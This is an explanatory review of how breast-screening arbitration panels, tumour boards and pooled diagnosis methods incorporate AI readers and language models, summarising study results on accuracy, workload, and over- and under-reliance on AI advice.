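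If a third reader rules only on disagreements, the result is the same as a majority vote of three, because the third vote matters only when the first two differ. The majority formula still doesn't apply directly, because an arbiter usually knows what the first two readers decided and so isn't independent of them. The first two may not be independent of each other either, since only 12 of the 33 English centres hid the first reader's decision from the second.

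Panels see only women whom at least one reader flagged, so they can't find a cancer that every reader missed. Compared with recalling every flagged woman, arbitration can only raise specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared) and lower sensitivity (the share of cancers caught). A good panel raises specificity a lot and lowers sensitivity only a little.

### What panels achieved before AI

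*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, *Radiology*, 2018) provides the best baseline. It uses a year of routine data on 805,206 women from the 33 English centres. The first reader alone would have recalled 4.76% of the women, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Double Reading with Arbitration Improves Cancer Detection from Mammograms*. Recalling everyone whom either reader flagged would have raised the rate to 6.19%, but arbitration by a panel brought it down to 4.08%.

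The full process therefore recalled fewer women than one reader would have and found more cancers. The second reader alone spotted 627 of the 7,055 cancers detected. These tended to be smaller than the others and were more often ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), an early form that has not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do harm.

A second reader alone doesn't reduce recalls. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome*, Voogd, Strobbe and colleagues (2018) studied 99,013 Dutch mammograms that two people read without seeing each other's decisions. The second reader raised the recall rate from 3.0% to 3.6% and added 82 cancers to the 616 that single reading had found. In England, arbitration turned a higher recall rate into a lower one.

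The English figures count only detected cancers, so they leave out any that the panels dismissed. To find those, researchers have to follow the women the panels cleared and see whether symptoms or the next screening reveal a tumour.

### Where the AI enters

Frazer, Peña-Solorzano and colleagues report in *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening* that AI compares well with individual radiologists but can't match the multi-reader systems of countries such as Australia, Sweden and the UK. Programmes have therefore mostly tried fitting AI into double reading rather than having it replace the whole process.

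The software can act as the second reader, in which case the panel settles disagreements between one person and a machine. This saves a great deal of reading. The software can also act as a third reader, so that the panel considers women whom both human readers cleared. This saves no reading and adds to the panel's work, but it may catch cancers that the readers missed. Programmes can also use AI for triage, sorting mammograms by risk to decide how much human attention each one gets. In MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial, one radiologist read the lower-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones.

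### AI as second reader in London

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of arbitration with AI. The researchers took the mammograms of 50,000 women from two NHS centres in London, mostly from 2016, and analysed 45,602 after exclusions. Because the images were old, the researchers knew which women had been diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. Google made the software and employs several of the co-authors.

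The study compared two ways of reading the same women's mammograms. The human arm used the two original readers' decisions, while in the AI arm the software replaced the second reader. When a centre's own rules called for arbitration, two of 22 accredited readers examined the case together and agreed on a verdict. They looked at the current and earlier mammograms first. In the AI arm, they then saw the boxes the software had drawn around suspicious areas, along with the first reader's opinion. The pairs arbitrated 8,732 cases across the two arms, and their decisions did not affect any patients.

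The table separates screen-detected cancers, which the original programme found at the time; interval cancers, which were found through symptoms before the next screening; and next-round cancers, which were found at that next screening, about three years later. The "Before" figures count a woman as recalled if either reader flagged her.

| | Human arm, before | Human arm, after | AI arm, before | AI arm, after |
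|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, screen-detected cancers (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Sensitivity, interval cancers (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Sensitivity, next-round cancers (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Sensitivity, all cancers (723) | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| Specificity (44,879 healthy women) | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

The overall sensitivities look poor because the original programme had not found just over half of the 723 cancers, and some of those may not have been visible yet. The 100% is less impressive than it looks because cancers counted as screen-detected only if an original reader had flagged them. The human arm therefore could not have missed any before arbitration.

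In the AI arm, the pairs cleared roughly 3,900 healthy women whom the first reader or the software had flagged. They also cleared about 117 women who had cancer, or about one for every 33 healthy women spared further tests.

Most of these losses were cancers that AI might have caught early. Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged about 124 of the 371 interval and next-round cancers, compared with 51 in the human arm. After arbitration, the totals were 31 and 21. The panels thus reduced the AI arm's lead from about 73 cancers to 10. They also removed the extra false alarms, so the two arms' final results were nearly equal.

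Warren and colleagues conclude that AI was "noninferior" as a second reader, meaning that neither sensitivity nor specificity was more than five percentage points worse. The differences slightly favoured the AI arm. But five points is a generous margin for specificity, since a drop that large would mean more than 2,200 extra false alarms among these women. Warren and colleagues acknowledge that they could have designed the study for a narrower margin.

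### The 93 overruled cancers

The software had correctly recommended recall in 93 of the cancer cases that the pairs dismissed, so these cases count as under-reliance. They included 13 screen-detected cancers, 28 interval cancers and 52 next-round cancers.

It would be unfair to call all of these rejections mistakes. For 84 of the women, experts had marked where the cancer was or would later appear, so Warren and colleagues could compare those locations with the software's boxes. In 36 of these cases, the software had marked the wrong place. A pair that examined the box and saw healthy tissue had good reason to reject it. Recalling the woman might still have uncovered the cancer, but only if the further tests happened to cover tissue outside the marked area.

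In another 20 cases, the software had marked the cancer but also at least one area without cancer. Four women had more than one cancer, and the software had located one and missed another. In the remaining 24 cases, it had marked only the cancer, and these decisions are the hardest to defend. Even these look easier in hindsight than they were, because the pairs did not know that a tumour would be found in the next three years.

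False boxes may have led pairs to discount the correct ones. The overruled cancer cases averaged 1.27 false boxes each, compared with 0.52 for all cancer cases. The software also showed no scores, so a pair couldn't tell whether a flag had scored high or barely crossed the threshold.

Earlier mammograms probably mattered too, because the readers could compare them with a woman's new images and the software could not. Earlier images were available for 75% of the overruled cancers, compared with about half of all arbitrated cases in the AI arm. If an area hasn't changed in three years, a reader may reasonably conclude that it is harmless, although some cancers grow too slowly to show a change in that time.

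The readers were lukewarm about the software. Of the 21 who completed a survey, 15 "somewhat trusted" it, the second-lowest of five options. Only one of the 22 readers had used AI before, and their training consisted of a ten-minute video, 100 example cases and a short pilot. More experience, with feedback on which flagged cases turned out to be cancer, might change how often they overrule it.

The pairs were usually right to overrule the software. They did so for 2,307 healthy women and the 93 with cancer, so about 96% of these decisions were correct. But cancer is rare even among arbitrated cases, so a pair that dismissed all 8,732 without looking would have been right 93% of the time while missing every cancer among them.

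### When only the AI is suspicious

The panels in the ScreenTrustCAD trial at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital were deciding about current patients, whereas the London pairs knew that their decisions would not affect anyone. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports on 55,581 women whose mammograms were read by two radiologists and by software from Lunit, a South Korean company that reimbursed the hospital's costs. No reader had access to the other two readings. If any of the three flagged a case, two radiologists discussed it, and they could see the software's scores and markings.

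Because every woman had all three readings, the researchers could work out what different combinations would have achieved. One radiologist plus AI flagged 21% more women than two radiologists did, but after the panels discussed the flagged cases, this combination led to 4% fewer recalls and found 261 cancers instead of 250. The panels also knew the second radiologist's opinion, so these results only approximate what would happen if AI replaced a radiologist.

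A later analysis of the trial grouped the cases by who or what had flagged them. The percentages in the table come from AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, and the last column shows their product as cancers found per 1,000 women flagged.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Panel recalled | Cancer among those recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
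| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

Panels were three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by a single radiologist as one flagged only by AI. Yet among the women they recalled, cancer was more than six times as common in the AI group. Medigate News' *Despite strong performance from AI, fewer recalls from AI-flagged cases* describes this as a "trust gap". The researchers more cautiously suggested that radiologists rely differently on AI and on colleagues, and that the signs in the AI-flagged images may have been less obvious to the human eye.

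A gap like this can appear even if a panel treats both sources identically. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a panel recalls any woman whose images suggest at least a 2% chance of cancer. If radiologists mostly flag faint signs that carry a 3% chance, the panel will recall many of these women and find few cancers. If the software flags a few striking images and many harmless ones that any radiologist can rule out, the panel will recall few women and find cancer in a large share of them. The cancer rate among recalled women therefore can't show whether the panel treats the two sources alike, and the women it dismissed are the important group for that question.

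Dembrower and colleagues offer another explanation. When only the AI has flagged a case, the panel knows that two radiologists have already found nothing, and this nudges it towards clearing the woman. Considering those readings is sensible, because they are evidence. But a case flagged by only one radiologist also has two negative readings, one from the other radiologist and one from the AI. The panels seem to have given negative readings more weight when both came from radiologists.

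The third row of the table supports the same conclusion. When both radiologists flagged a mammogram and the AI did not, panels recalled more than half of the women and found cancer in one in 40 of those recalled. Panels may therefore have trusted their colleagues' suspicions too much and the software's flags too little. A radiologist can explain a concern to the panel, and may even be a member of it, while software can only show an outline and a score.

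Interval cancers should eventually help distinguish between these explanations. If many of the women whose AI flags were dismissed later develop cancer in the place the software marked, the case for under-reliance will be much stronger. The researchers planned this follow-up but had not done it when the analysis by type of flag appeared.

### The same question in three other countries

Other programmes have had panels review the cases of women flagged only by AI. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on the GEMINI study, which covered 10,889 women in the Grampian region of Scotland. If the usual process cleared a woman but the AI flagged her, two or three senior readers reviewed her case. The study team told these readers to recall women even for subtle changes that might point to cancer.

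*Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar extra review in Hungary, where a single experienced arbiter reviewed each case once the system was in routine use. In the German study *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), the ordinary consensus conference of two readers and a programme director reviewed the cases of women with the software's highest risk score. The Swedish and German figures in the table are the results of double reading plus AI minus those of double reading alone.

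| Study | Flagged only by AI | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 100 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dembrower and colleagues, Sweden | 1,898 | 87 (4.6%) | 19 | 1.0 |
| de Vries and colleagues, Scotland | 1,345 | 55 (4.1%) | 11 | 0.8 |
| Ng and colleagues, Hungary, routine use | 1,186 | 48 (4.0%) | 11 | 0.9 |
| Lehnen and colleagues, Germany | 861 | 149 (17.3%) | 10 | 1.2 |

The German panel recalled about four times as large a share of these women as the others, but found only slightly more cancers per 100 flags. If the Swedish panels had been dismissing many visible cancers because they distrusted the AI, the German panel should have found noticeably more. This is some evidence against strong distrust, but it is not conclusive, because the cancer counts are small and the programmes used different software, thresholds and rules. In Scotland and Hungary, for example, one reader had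 already flagged some of the women and an arbiter had cleared them.

Four of the 11 extra cancers in Scotland were in women whose cases had already gone to arbitration, so the software prompted the service to reopen cases that a third reader had closed.

The Scottish reviewers spent less than 30 seconds on 63% of cases and less than a minute on about 90%. They based over half of their dismissals on the lack of notable change from earlier mammograms. They recalled 0.8% of the women they considered for under 30 seconds and 17% of those they considered for one to two minutes, probably because worrying images take longer to judge. Three of the seven women they recalled after the shortest reviews had cancer.

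In the German study, the panel didn't hold recalls down. Adding AI helped find ten more cancers, but it increased cases at the conference from 1,403 to 2,264 and recalls from 689 to 838. That is about 15 extra recalls per extra cancer, compared with five in Scotland. Nine of the ten cancers were invasive and of a usually slow-growing type, so some of these women may have received treatment they did not need. The software also missed 13 cancers that human readers found, including four triple-negative cancers, which are aggressive. This is a reason to be cautious about removing a reader, although the numbers are too small to establish a pattern.

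None of these studies directly tests whether a panel judges AI flags better than one person. The Hungarian programme comes closest. During an extended pilot, three arbiters assessed every flagged case separately, and one of them made the final decision using all three opinions. Of the 22 women recalled, 13 had cancer. In routine use, with one arbiter per case, 11 of 48 did. Three opinions look better than one, but the programme changed the software's threshold between the two phases, and the pilot was also a training period. A fair test would give the same flagged mammograms to single arbiters and to panels.

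### A reader between the AI and the panel

Programmes can also have a reader consider the AI's warning before any panel does, as in PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women at 12 sites. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes software that labels some mammograms "normal" and has a "safety net" for highly suspicious ones. If a radiologist judges a highly suspicious mammogram to be normal, the software shows a warning and marks the suspicious area, and the radiologist can accept or reject the warning. Some of the researchers work for Vara, the company that makes the software.

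Radiologists saw 2,233 of these warnings and accepted 1,077. About half of the accepted cases ended in a recall, and 204 of the 541 women recalled had cancer. In the four studies above, panels recalled between 4% and 17% of women flagged only by AI. The PRAIM panels may have been more receptive because a colleague had also come to find the case suspicious. But the cases that reached the conference were probably also stronger, because the safety net flagged only 1.5% of mammograms and readers had already rejected the weaker warnings.

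This arrangement barely changed the panels' workload. After statistical adjustment, the consensus rate was 113 per 1,000 women with AI and 111 without. The cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, and recalls were slightly lower with AI. The drawback is that a single radiologist rejected more than half of the warnings before a group could consider them. Only long-term follow-up can show how many of the women whose warnings were rejected had cancer.

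PRAIM also suggests a way to reduce panels' workload. In the AI group, the software had labelled the mammograms normal in about a quarter of the conference cases. These 8,032 cases led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses. In a simulation by Eisemann and colleagues, accepting every "normal" label without a human reading made the consensus rate 19% lower than in the group without AI. But those 20 women would have received a normal result without a panel reviewing their mammograms.

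Conferences affected how radiologists used the AI. Radiologists could choose between the AI viewer and their usual one, but annotations did not transfer well between them, so conferences were easier if everyone had used the same viewer. Some radiologists therefore read the "normal" mammograms with AI and switched to their usual software for the rest, including the suspicious cases the safety net was meant to catch. This made the groups with and without AI so different that the researchers had to change their analysis plan. They corrected for the imbalance statistically, but some bias could remain because PRAIM was not randomised.

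### How work moves from readers to panels

Using AI as the second reader halves the number of human reads but gives panels more cases to arbitrate. In the London study, human reads fell from 91,204 to 45,602. Arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158 (142%) at one centre and from 2,558 to 3,125 (22%) at the other.

Warren and colleagues estimate that the change would save 40% of reading time, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single read. The 1,834 extra arbitrations would then take as long as 9,170 reads. Subtracting these from the 45,602 reads saved leaves 36,432, which is 40% of the original 91,204.

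This is somewhat optimistic, because the 91,204 reads don't include the time panels already spent on arbitration. The 3,449 arbitrations in the human arm were equivalent to another 17,245 reads, and if the starting total includes them, the saving is 34%. The software also couldn't process the mammograms of 8.7% of the original 50,000 women, for reasons such as breast implants or an unusual number of images. Two people would still have to read those mammograms, which reduces the saving to about 31%.

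The saving also depends on how long an arbitration is assumed to take. At the Scottish centre, a normal read takes 30 to 60 seconds and an arbitration 60 to 120, so the ratio of arbitration time to reading time is closer to two than to five. With a ratio of two, the London saving would be 43%, before allowing for the women whom the software couldn't process. If an arbitration lasts five times as long as a read and occupies two people, it takes ten times as much staff time, and the saving falls to 22%. The ratio would have to reach about 25 before AI saved no time.

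So the saving is probably real, but arbitration would make up more of the remaining work. With a ratio of five, it would grow from 9% to 32% of all human reading time at the first London centre, and from 22% to 41% at the second. A programme short of radiologists could have too few arbiters even if it has enough readers, particularly if it reserves arbitration for senior staff. In Scotland, a pool of five people did the extra reviews.

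Larger panels reduce the number of human reads that AI saves. De Vries and colleagues simulated a workflow in which AI replaces the second reader only when it agrees with the first that a woman is healthy, and senior staff also review the women whom only the AI flags. The number of human reads would fall by 31% with one person reviewing each of these women, 25% with two and 19% with three. The study didn't compare panel decisions with those of a single reviewer, so it doesn't show whether the second and third opinions are worth the extra reads.

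### Why the local arbitration rule matters

NHS guidance lets each screening service set its own reading policy, and the two London centres used the two main options. The first arbitrated only disagreements, so a woman whom both readers flagged went straight to further tests. The second arbitrated every flagged case, even when both readers agreed.

This explains much of the difference between 142% and 22%. The second centre's panels already reviewed everyone a reader had flagged, so AI could add only the women whom it alone flagged. At the first centre, AI also led to more disagreements. The published rates imply that a reader and the software agreed on roughly half as many recalls as two human readers had, so many women who would once have bypassed the panel now needed its decision.

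The rule may also explain why AI appeared to improve recall at only one centre. The recall rate fell from 4.3% to 3.7% at the first centre but hardly changed at the second (4.1% to 4.2%). The first centre's panels reviewed many more cases in the AI arm, so they had more chances to clear healthy women. The extra arbitration, rather than the software, probably caused some of the drop, and the centre might have achieved part of it without AI by sending agreed recalls to a panel.

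However, a panel that reviews agreed recalls can overturn two readers who were both right. After arbitration in the AI arm, the second centre kept 90.7% of screen-detected cancers and the first kept 94.1%. The difference could be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if panels sometimes make this mistake.

Human readers seem to adapt to the rule. Before arbitration, the second centre's readers flagged 11.2% of healthy women, compared with 6.4% at the first, perhaps because they knew that a panel would check every flag. After arbitration, the two centres had almost the same specificity. The software made similar decisions at both centres because its threshold stays the same, whatever happens after a flag, unless someone changes it.

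A governance committee that approves a flagging threshold also decides how many cases the panel will review. The Hungarian programme raised its threshold before routine use because the arbiters could not handle the caseload, and the share of women needing an extra review fell from 11.2% to 7.4%. In a simulation by Ng and colleagues, an even stricter threshold would have cut that share to 2.9% and still detected ten of the 11 extra cancers.

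## Tumour boards and pooled diagnoses

A breast-screening panel either recalls a woman or clears her. Doctors who diagnose an unexplained illness or plan a cancer patient's treatment have many more options. Several of them can discuss a case until they agree, as a tumour board does, or each can answer separately and a fixed rule can combine the answers. Researchers have tried adding AI to both arrangements. Even for groups without AI, *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett et al., 2019) noted little evidence that group approaches make diagnoses more accurate, although hospitals routinely use case conferences and tumour boards.

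### How a tumour board decides

A tumour board is a meeting where surgeons, oncologists, radiologists, pathologists and other specialists agree on a plan for each cancer patient. They review the patient's history, scans and tissue samples, then recommend surgery, drugs, radiotherapy, a clinical trial, more tests or monitoring.

*OpenTumorBoard* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) transcribed 219 recorded tumour board meetings from YouTube, covering 611 cases. The median case took 17 minutes, with seven slides and 28 turns of speech. At that pace, a two-hour meeting would cover seven patients. Routine boards may well move faster, because people who publish a recording probably choose difficult or instructive cases.

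One case shows how discussion can improve a decision. Early on, someone proposed irradiating the area around a man's prostate again. The radiation oncologist pointed out that he had already received 71.8 gray, a large dose, and the board dropped the idea. After 32 turns, the members agreed to monitor how quickly his level of PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer, was doubling.

Rank may affect who is willing to make such a correction. Li and colleagues labelled speakers by specialty but not by seniority, so readers can't tell from their transcripts how often junior members defer. If the head of surgery speaks first, a junior doctor with doubts has to contradict a superior in front of colleagues. Stasser and Titus found that even groups of equals tend to adopt the view most members held at the start, and a hierarchy would probably strengthen that tendency.

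Senior doctors aren't always reliably better than junior ones, which weakens the case for deferring to them. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, found similar accuracy among senior doctors, doctors in specialised training and more junior trainees. Those doctors were diagnosing written cases, and experience may matter more in planning treatment. Still, a chair loses little by asking the most junior members to speak first.

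### Language models as advisers

Most studies of AI and tumour boards have tested the AI outside board meetings. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* (Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 studies with 3,845 patients. In 29 of the studies, researchers compared a model's recommendations with a board's decisions. For breast cancer, agreement ranged from 16% to 94%, depending on the model, the prompt and the study's methods. Models tended to agree with boards more often on common cancers with detailed guidelines than on rare ones such as sarcoma. In brain cancer, GPT-4 tended to recommend treatment in borderline cases.

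*Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* (2026) describes a rare study in which a working board received AI advice. For each of 17 patients, the board discussed the case as usual and reached a decision before seeing recommendations from two small models running locally. Members could then change their plan. They substantially improved it in one case, after one model's recommendations highlighted a follow-up examination that nobody had yet performed. With so few patients, the true rate of improvement could be anywhere from zero to 29%.

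The board in this study made its first decision before seeing the AI's advice, so the researchers could see exactly what the advice changed. But a group that has just reached agreement may be reluctant to reopen a case, so the same advice might have had more effect if it had come earlier.

Some researchers use models to simulate the whole board. Li and colleagues gave 14 models the case summaries and slides from real meetings. The best, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 2.78 out of 5 for how closely its conclusions matched those of the real boards. Another language model assigned the scores, which the researchers have not yet checked against clinicians' judgement.

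A simulated board can also have correlated errors. Konzmann and colleagues cite a system in which AI agents playing different specialists achieved 98% accuracy in gynaecological cancer, compared with about 88% for single agents. However, *TumorBoard* (2026) warns that agents may repeat the assumptions of one underlying model and amplify an early error, so their consensus can be circular even if it reads fluently. The paper therefore credits a group of agents with an improvement only if the group still outperforms a single model given the same sources and computing budget.

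### Why agreement with the board is a weak measure

In most of these studies, the board is both the AI's intended user and the standard for judging it. In the head-and-neck study, scoring the models only against the board's original plan would have counted the one suggestion that improved a patient's care as a disagreement, and advice that changed nothing as a success. A model that always agreed with the board could reassure its members or stand in where no board exists, but it could not correct the board's mistakes.

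High agreement can also be easy to achieve. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* (2026) compared several models with a board's 107 decisions on cancers of the liver, pancreas and bile ducts, and found agreement of roughly 60–70%. The board chose chemotherapy in 77 of those cases, so a program that recommended chemotherapy for everyone would have matched its choice of treatment type 72% of the time. The researchers caution that a board's decision isn't necessarily the only correct one, since it reflects local practice and each patient's circumstances.

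Tumour boards also revise their own decisions. *Chat GPT Performance in Multi-Disciplinary Boards* summarises a study by Somashekhar and colleagues of IBM's Watson for Oncology, an early system for recommending cancer treatment. The system agreed with a board's past breast-cancer decisions in 73% of cases. After the board reviewed the disagreements blind, agreement rose to 93%. It was reasonable to look again, since some of the original decisions were two years old. But because the board reconsidered only the disagreements, agreement could not have fallen.

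Agreement may also reflect a shared mistake. In the 30 gastrointestinal cases in *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, the model was more likely to depart from guidelines when the board did. Both may have been right to treat complicated patients differently, or both may have been wrong, and it's impossible to tell which from their agreement. Disagreement is also ambiguous. In *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors* (2026), one model matched the board well, while another was more cautious and matched it less. Whether that caution was a fault depends on what would have happened to the patients.

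Konzmann and colleagues found that only eight of the 31 studies hid from raters whether a recommendation came from the AI or the board, and only four systematically separated trivial disagreements from serious ones. Blinding doesn't solve the underlying problem of using the board's decision as the standard. In *Evaluating reasoning models for therapy recommendations in gastrointestinal stromal tumors* (2026), raters didn't know the source of each recommendation but still scored how closely it matched the board's decision. As a useful check, two surgeons also compared the divergent recommendations with German guidelines. Reviews can have the same weakness. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0* (2026) includes only studies that compare AI with a human board.

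Researchers could start by giving the same cases to a second board. If two boards agree on only 70% of patients, nobody should expect an AI to agree with either of them on 95%. A stronger test would be to randomly assign cases to boards with and without AI advice and follow the patients. This could also show whether the advice saves meeting time, which none of the 31 studies measured.

### Pooling separate diagnoses

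Diagnosis is easier to score than treatment because many cases have a known answer. Zöller and colleagues used 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform for doctors and trainees. Each case describes a patient's symptoms, history and test results, and the platform's editors approve the correct diagnosis before anyone attempts the case. Physicians supplied 40,762 answers, each a single diagnosis or a ranked list. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each listed their five most likely diagnoses. The physicians didn't discuss the cases or see the models' answers.

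Software first matched different names for the same disease. It then gave each diagnosis one point for each first place, half a point for each second place, a third of a point for each third place, and so on. It multiplied these points by a weight reflecting the accuracy of whoever gave the diagnosis, and added them up. The invented example in the table gives everyone the same weight.

| Diagnosis | Physician A | Physician B | AI | Total |
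|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | 2nd: 0.5 | 2nd: 0.5 | 1st: 1 | 2.0 |
| Pneumonia | 1st: 1 | Not listed | 2nd: 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Heart failure | Not listed | 1st: 1 | Not listed | 1.0 |

The group ranks pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs) first, although neither physician did. In the study, each model had its own weight, while all physicians shared one because many of them had answered only a few cases. The researchers set the weights using a fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest. A weight rose whenever the model or physician it applied to was right, and rose most when the others were wrong. Even with equal weights, groups that included AI generally did better than individual physicians or models.

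Physician-only groups became more accurate as they grew, although each extra physician added less. Individual physicians left the correct diagnosis off their list in 49% of cases, compared with 22% for groups of five. Four of the five models beat the average physician, and the five combined outperformed 85% of physicians. The combined models were better than any single model at including the correct diagnosis in their top five, but only about as good as the best model at ranking it first.

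Groups that combined physicians and models did best. Adding one of the two strongest models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician. Adding a physician also improved every model, even those that were more accurate than most physicians.

This happened because people and models made different mistakes. Depending on the model, the AI left out the correct diagnosis in 34–54% of cases, and an individual physician listed it in 30–38% of those. The models listed it in 31–51% of the cases that a physician missed. When a physician and a model both ranked a wrong diagnosis first, they seldom chose the same one, whereas two models did so more often. Because there are tens of thousands of possible diagnoses, wrong answers are spread across many of them, while points for the right one add up.

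Yes-or-no questions lack this protection, because everyone who is wrong gives the same answer. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) describes an experiment on cancer diagnosis in which participants working without AI were right 67.8% of the time. The majority formula gives 75.6% for three independent judges of that accuracy. Simulated committees reached only 70.5%, so shared errors eliminated about two-thirds of the possible gain.

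In the same experiment, people who had AI help while diagnosing shared fewer errors than people without it, and pooling their answers brought a larger gain. This complicates the concern that showing everyone the same AI output makes them err together. A good AI can prevent some people from making a mistake that many would make unaided. This explanation doesn't cover errors that the AI itself introduces.

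Other rules combine probabilities instead of rankings. *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* (2026) describes one for detecting a missing structure in a fetus's brain. The AI's estimate counts for 70% of the result when the clinician is junior and 50% when the clinician is senior. If the AI puts the probability of an abnormality at 80% and the clinician puts it at 40%, the result is 68% with a junior clinician and 60% with a senior one. Adding the AI raised senior clinicians' accuracy slightly, from 96.8% to 98.1%. A fixed rule makes each participant's influence explicit, but a hospital would have to check that the weights reflect accuracy rather than just seniority.

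Vignettes are an imperfect guide to a working hospital. The Human Diagnosis Project's editors may favour educational cases, leaving out some very difficult ones and too many routine ones. They also confirm that each vignette contains enough information to support the diagnosis, but on a ward someone first has to ask the right question or order the right test. Zöller and colleagues excluded cases with images and did not examine what treatment would follow from each diagnosis. They think the gains they found are probably an upper limit for clinical practice. Newer models may also make fewer errors for physicians to correct than the models they tested.

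### Keeping the AI's answer hidden

When people see AI advice before deciding, they have to tell good advice from bad, and they often can't. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), for example, physicians sometimes abandoned a correct diagnosis for the AI's incorrect one. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), Berger, Analytis and colleagues propose an alternative, the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI assess the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. The result is the same as a majority vote of three, as with a third reader in breast screening.

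Suppose a dermatologist examines a photograph of a mole without seeing the AI's answer and judges the mole benign. The AI has classified it as malignant, so the photograph goes to a second dermatologist, who also doesn't see the AI's answer. If the second dermatologist judges the mole malignant, the patient has a biopsy. If the first dermatologist had also called it malignant, the patient would have had a biopsy without a second opinion. Under the usual procedure, the first dermatologist would have seen the AI's warning and decided alone whether to change the diagnosis.

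If each person is right with probability *h*, the AI is right with probability *a*, and all their judgements are independent, the accuracy of the procedure is:

P(correct) = *ha* + *h*²(1 − *a*) + (1 − *h*)*ah*

The first term covers cases in which the first person and the AI are both right. In the second, the AI is wrong but both people are right, and in the third, the first person is wrong but the AI and the second person are right. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the result is 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168 = 0.826, which is better than a person or the AI alone.

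Berger and colleagues tested the confirmation tree on ten existing datasets containing more than 41,000 human decisions. Four concerned skin cancer or colonoscopy, and the others covered tasks such as spotting fake videos and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. The researchers combined the AI's answers with those of every possible pair of people who had worked without AI, then compared the results with decisions by people who had seen the AI's advice. The confirmation tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall.

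Most of the difference comes from cases where the first person and the AI disagree. The table applies the study's average rates to 1,000 cases.

| | Number of cases | Correct if a second person decides | Correct if the first person sees the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong | 210 | 149 | 71 |
| AI wrong, first person right | 130 | 61 | 104 |
| Total | 340 | 210 | 175 |

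People who saw advice that contradicted them mostly kept their own answer, which hurt them when the AI was right and helped them when it was wrong. The second person had no earlier answer to defend, but people tended to struggle with the cases the AI got wrong, so the second person rejected its wrong answers only 47% of the time.

The confirmation tree therefore improves overall accuracy but increases over-reliance. In the table, it accepts 69 of the 130 wrong AI answers, compared with 26 under the usual procedure. Across all ten datasets, compared with showing people the advice, the tree was 10.4 points more accurate when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. If those differences held elsewhere, the tree would improve overall accuracy only when the AI was right more than about 53% of the time. If accepting a wrong answer did twice as much harm as rejecting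 a right one, that threshold would rise to about 70%. The AI systems in the study were right 77% of the time on average.

The gains in the four medical datasets ranged from 1.1 to 4.7 points, and the smallest and largest could plausibly be due to chance. A second person was needed in 20% of cases for experienced colonoscopists and in about a third of skin cancer cases. The comparison also slightly favours the confirmation tree, which can use up to two people while the usual procedure uses only one, so part of the gain may come from the extra person and not from keeping the judgements separate.

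To break ties, the researchers reused answers from people who did not know that anyone disagreed about the case. In a hospital, a second doctor asked to break a tie would know that a colleague and the AI had reached different conclusions, which might make the doctor more careful or lead them to guess who had said what.

The procedure also needs a competent tie-breaker. It did worse than some forms of explained AI advice when people tried to identify fake hotel reviews, a task on which they were right only 51% of the time and the AI 87%. Berger and colleagues suggest reserving the strongest performers for disputed cases, since only a minority of cases are disputed. For hospitals choosing these doctors, a record of past accuracy would be a better guide than seniority.

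### Facts that only one member knows

Combining separate answers would probably have led to the wrong treatment for the man with prostate cancer, but one remark in the meeting was enough to prevent that. If five specialists had voted without talking, and only the radiation oncologist had known about the earlier dose, the vote could easily have been four to one for more radiation. A different rule for combining the votes would have changed the result only if it gave the radiation oncologist more weight than the other four together. The confirmation tree might not have consulted the radiation oncologist, because the first doctor and the AI could have agreed on radiation and closed the case if both had worked from a summary that omitted the dose.

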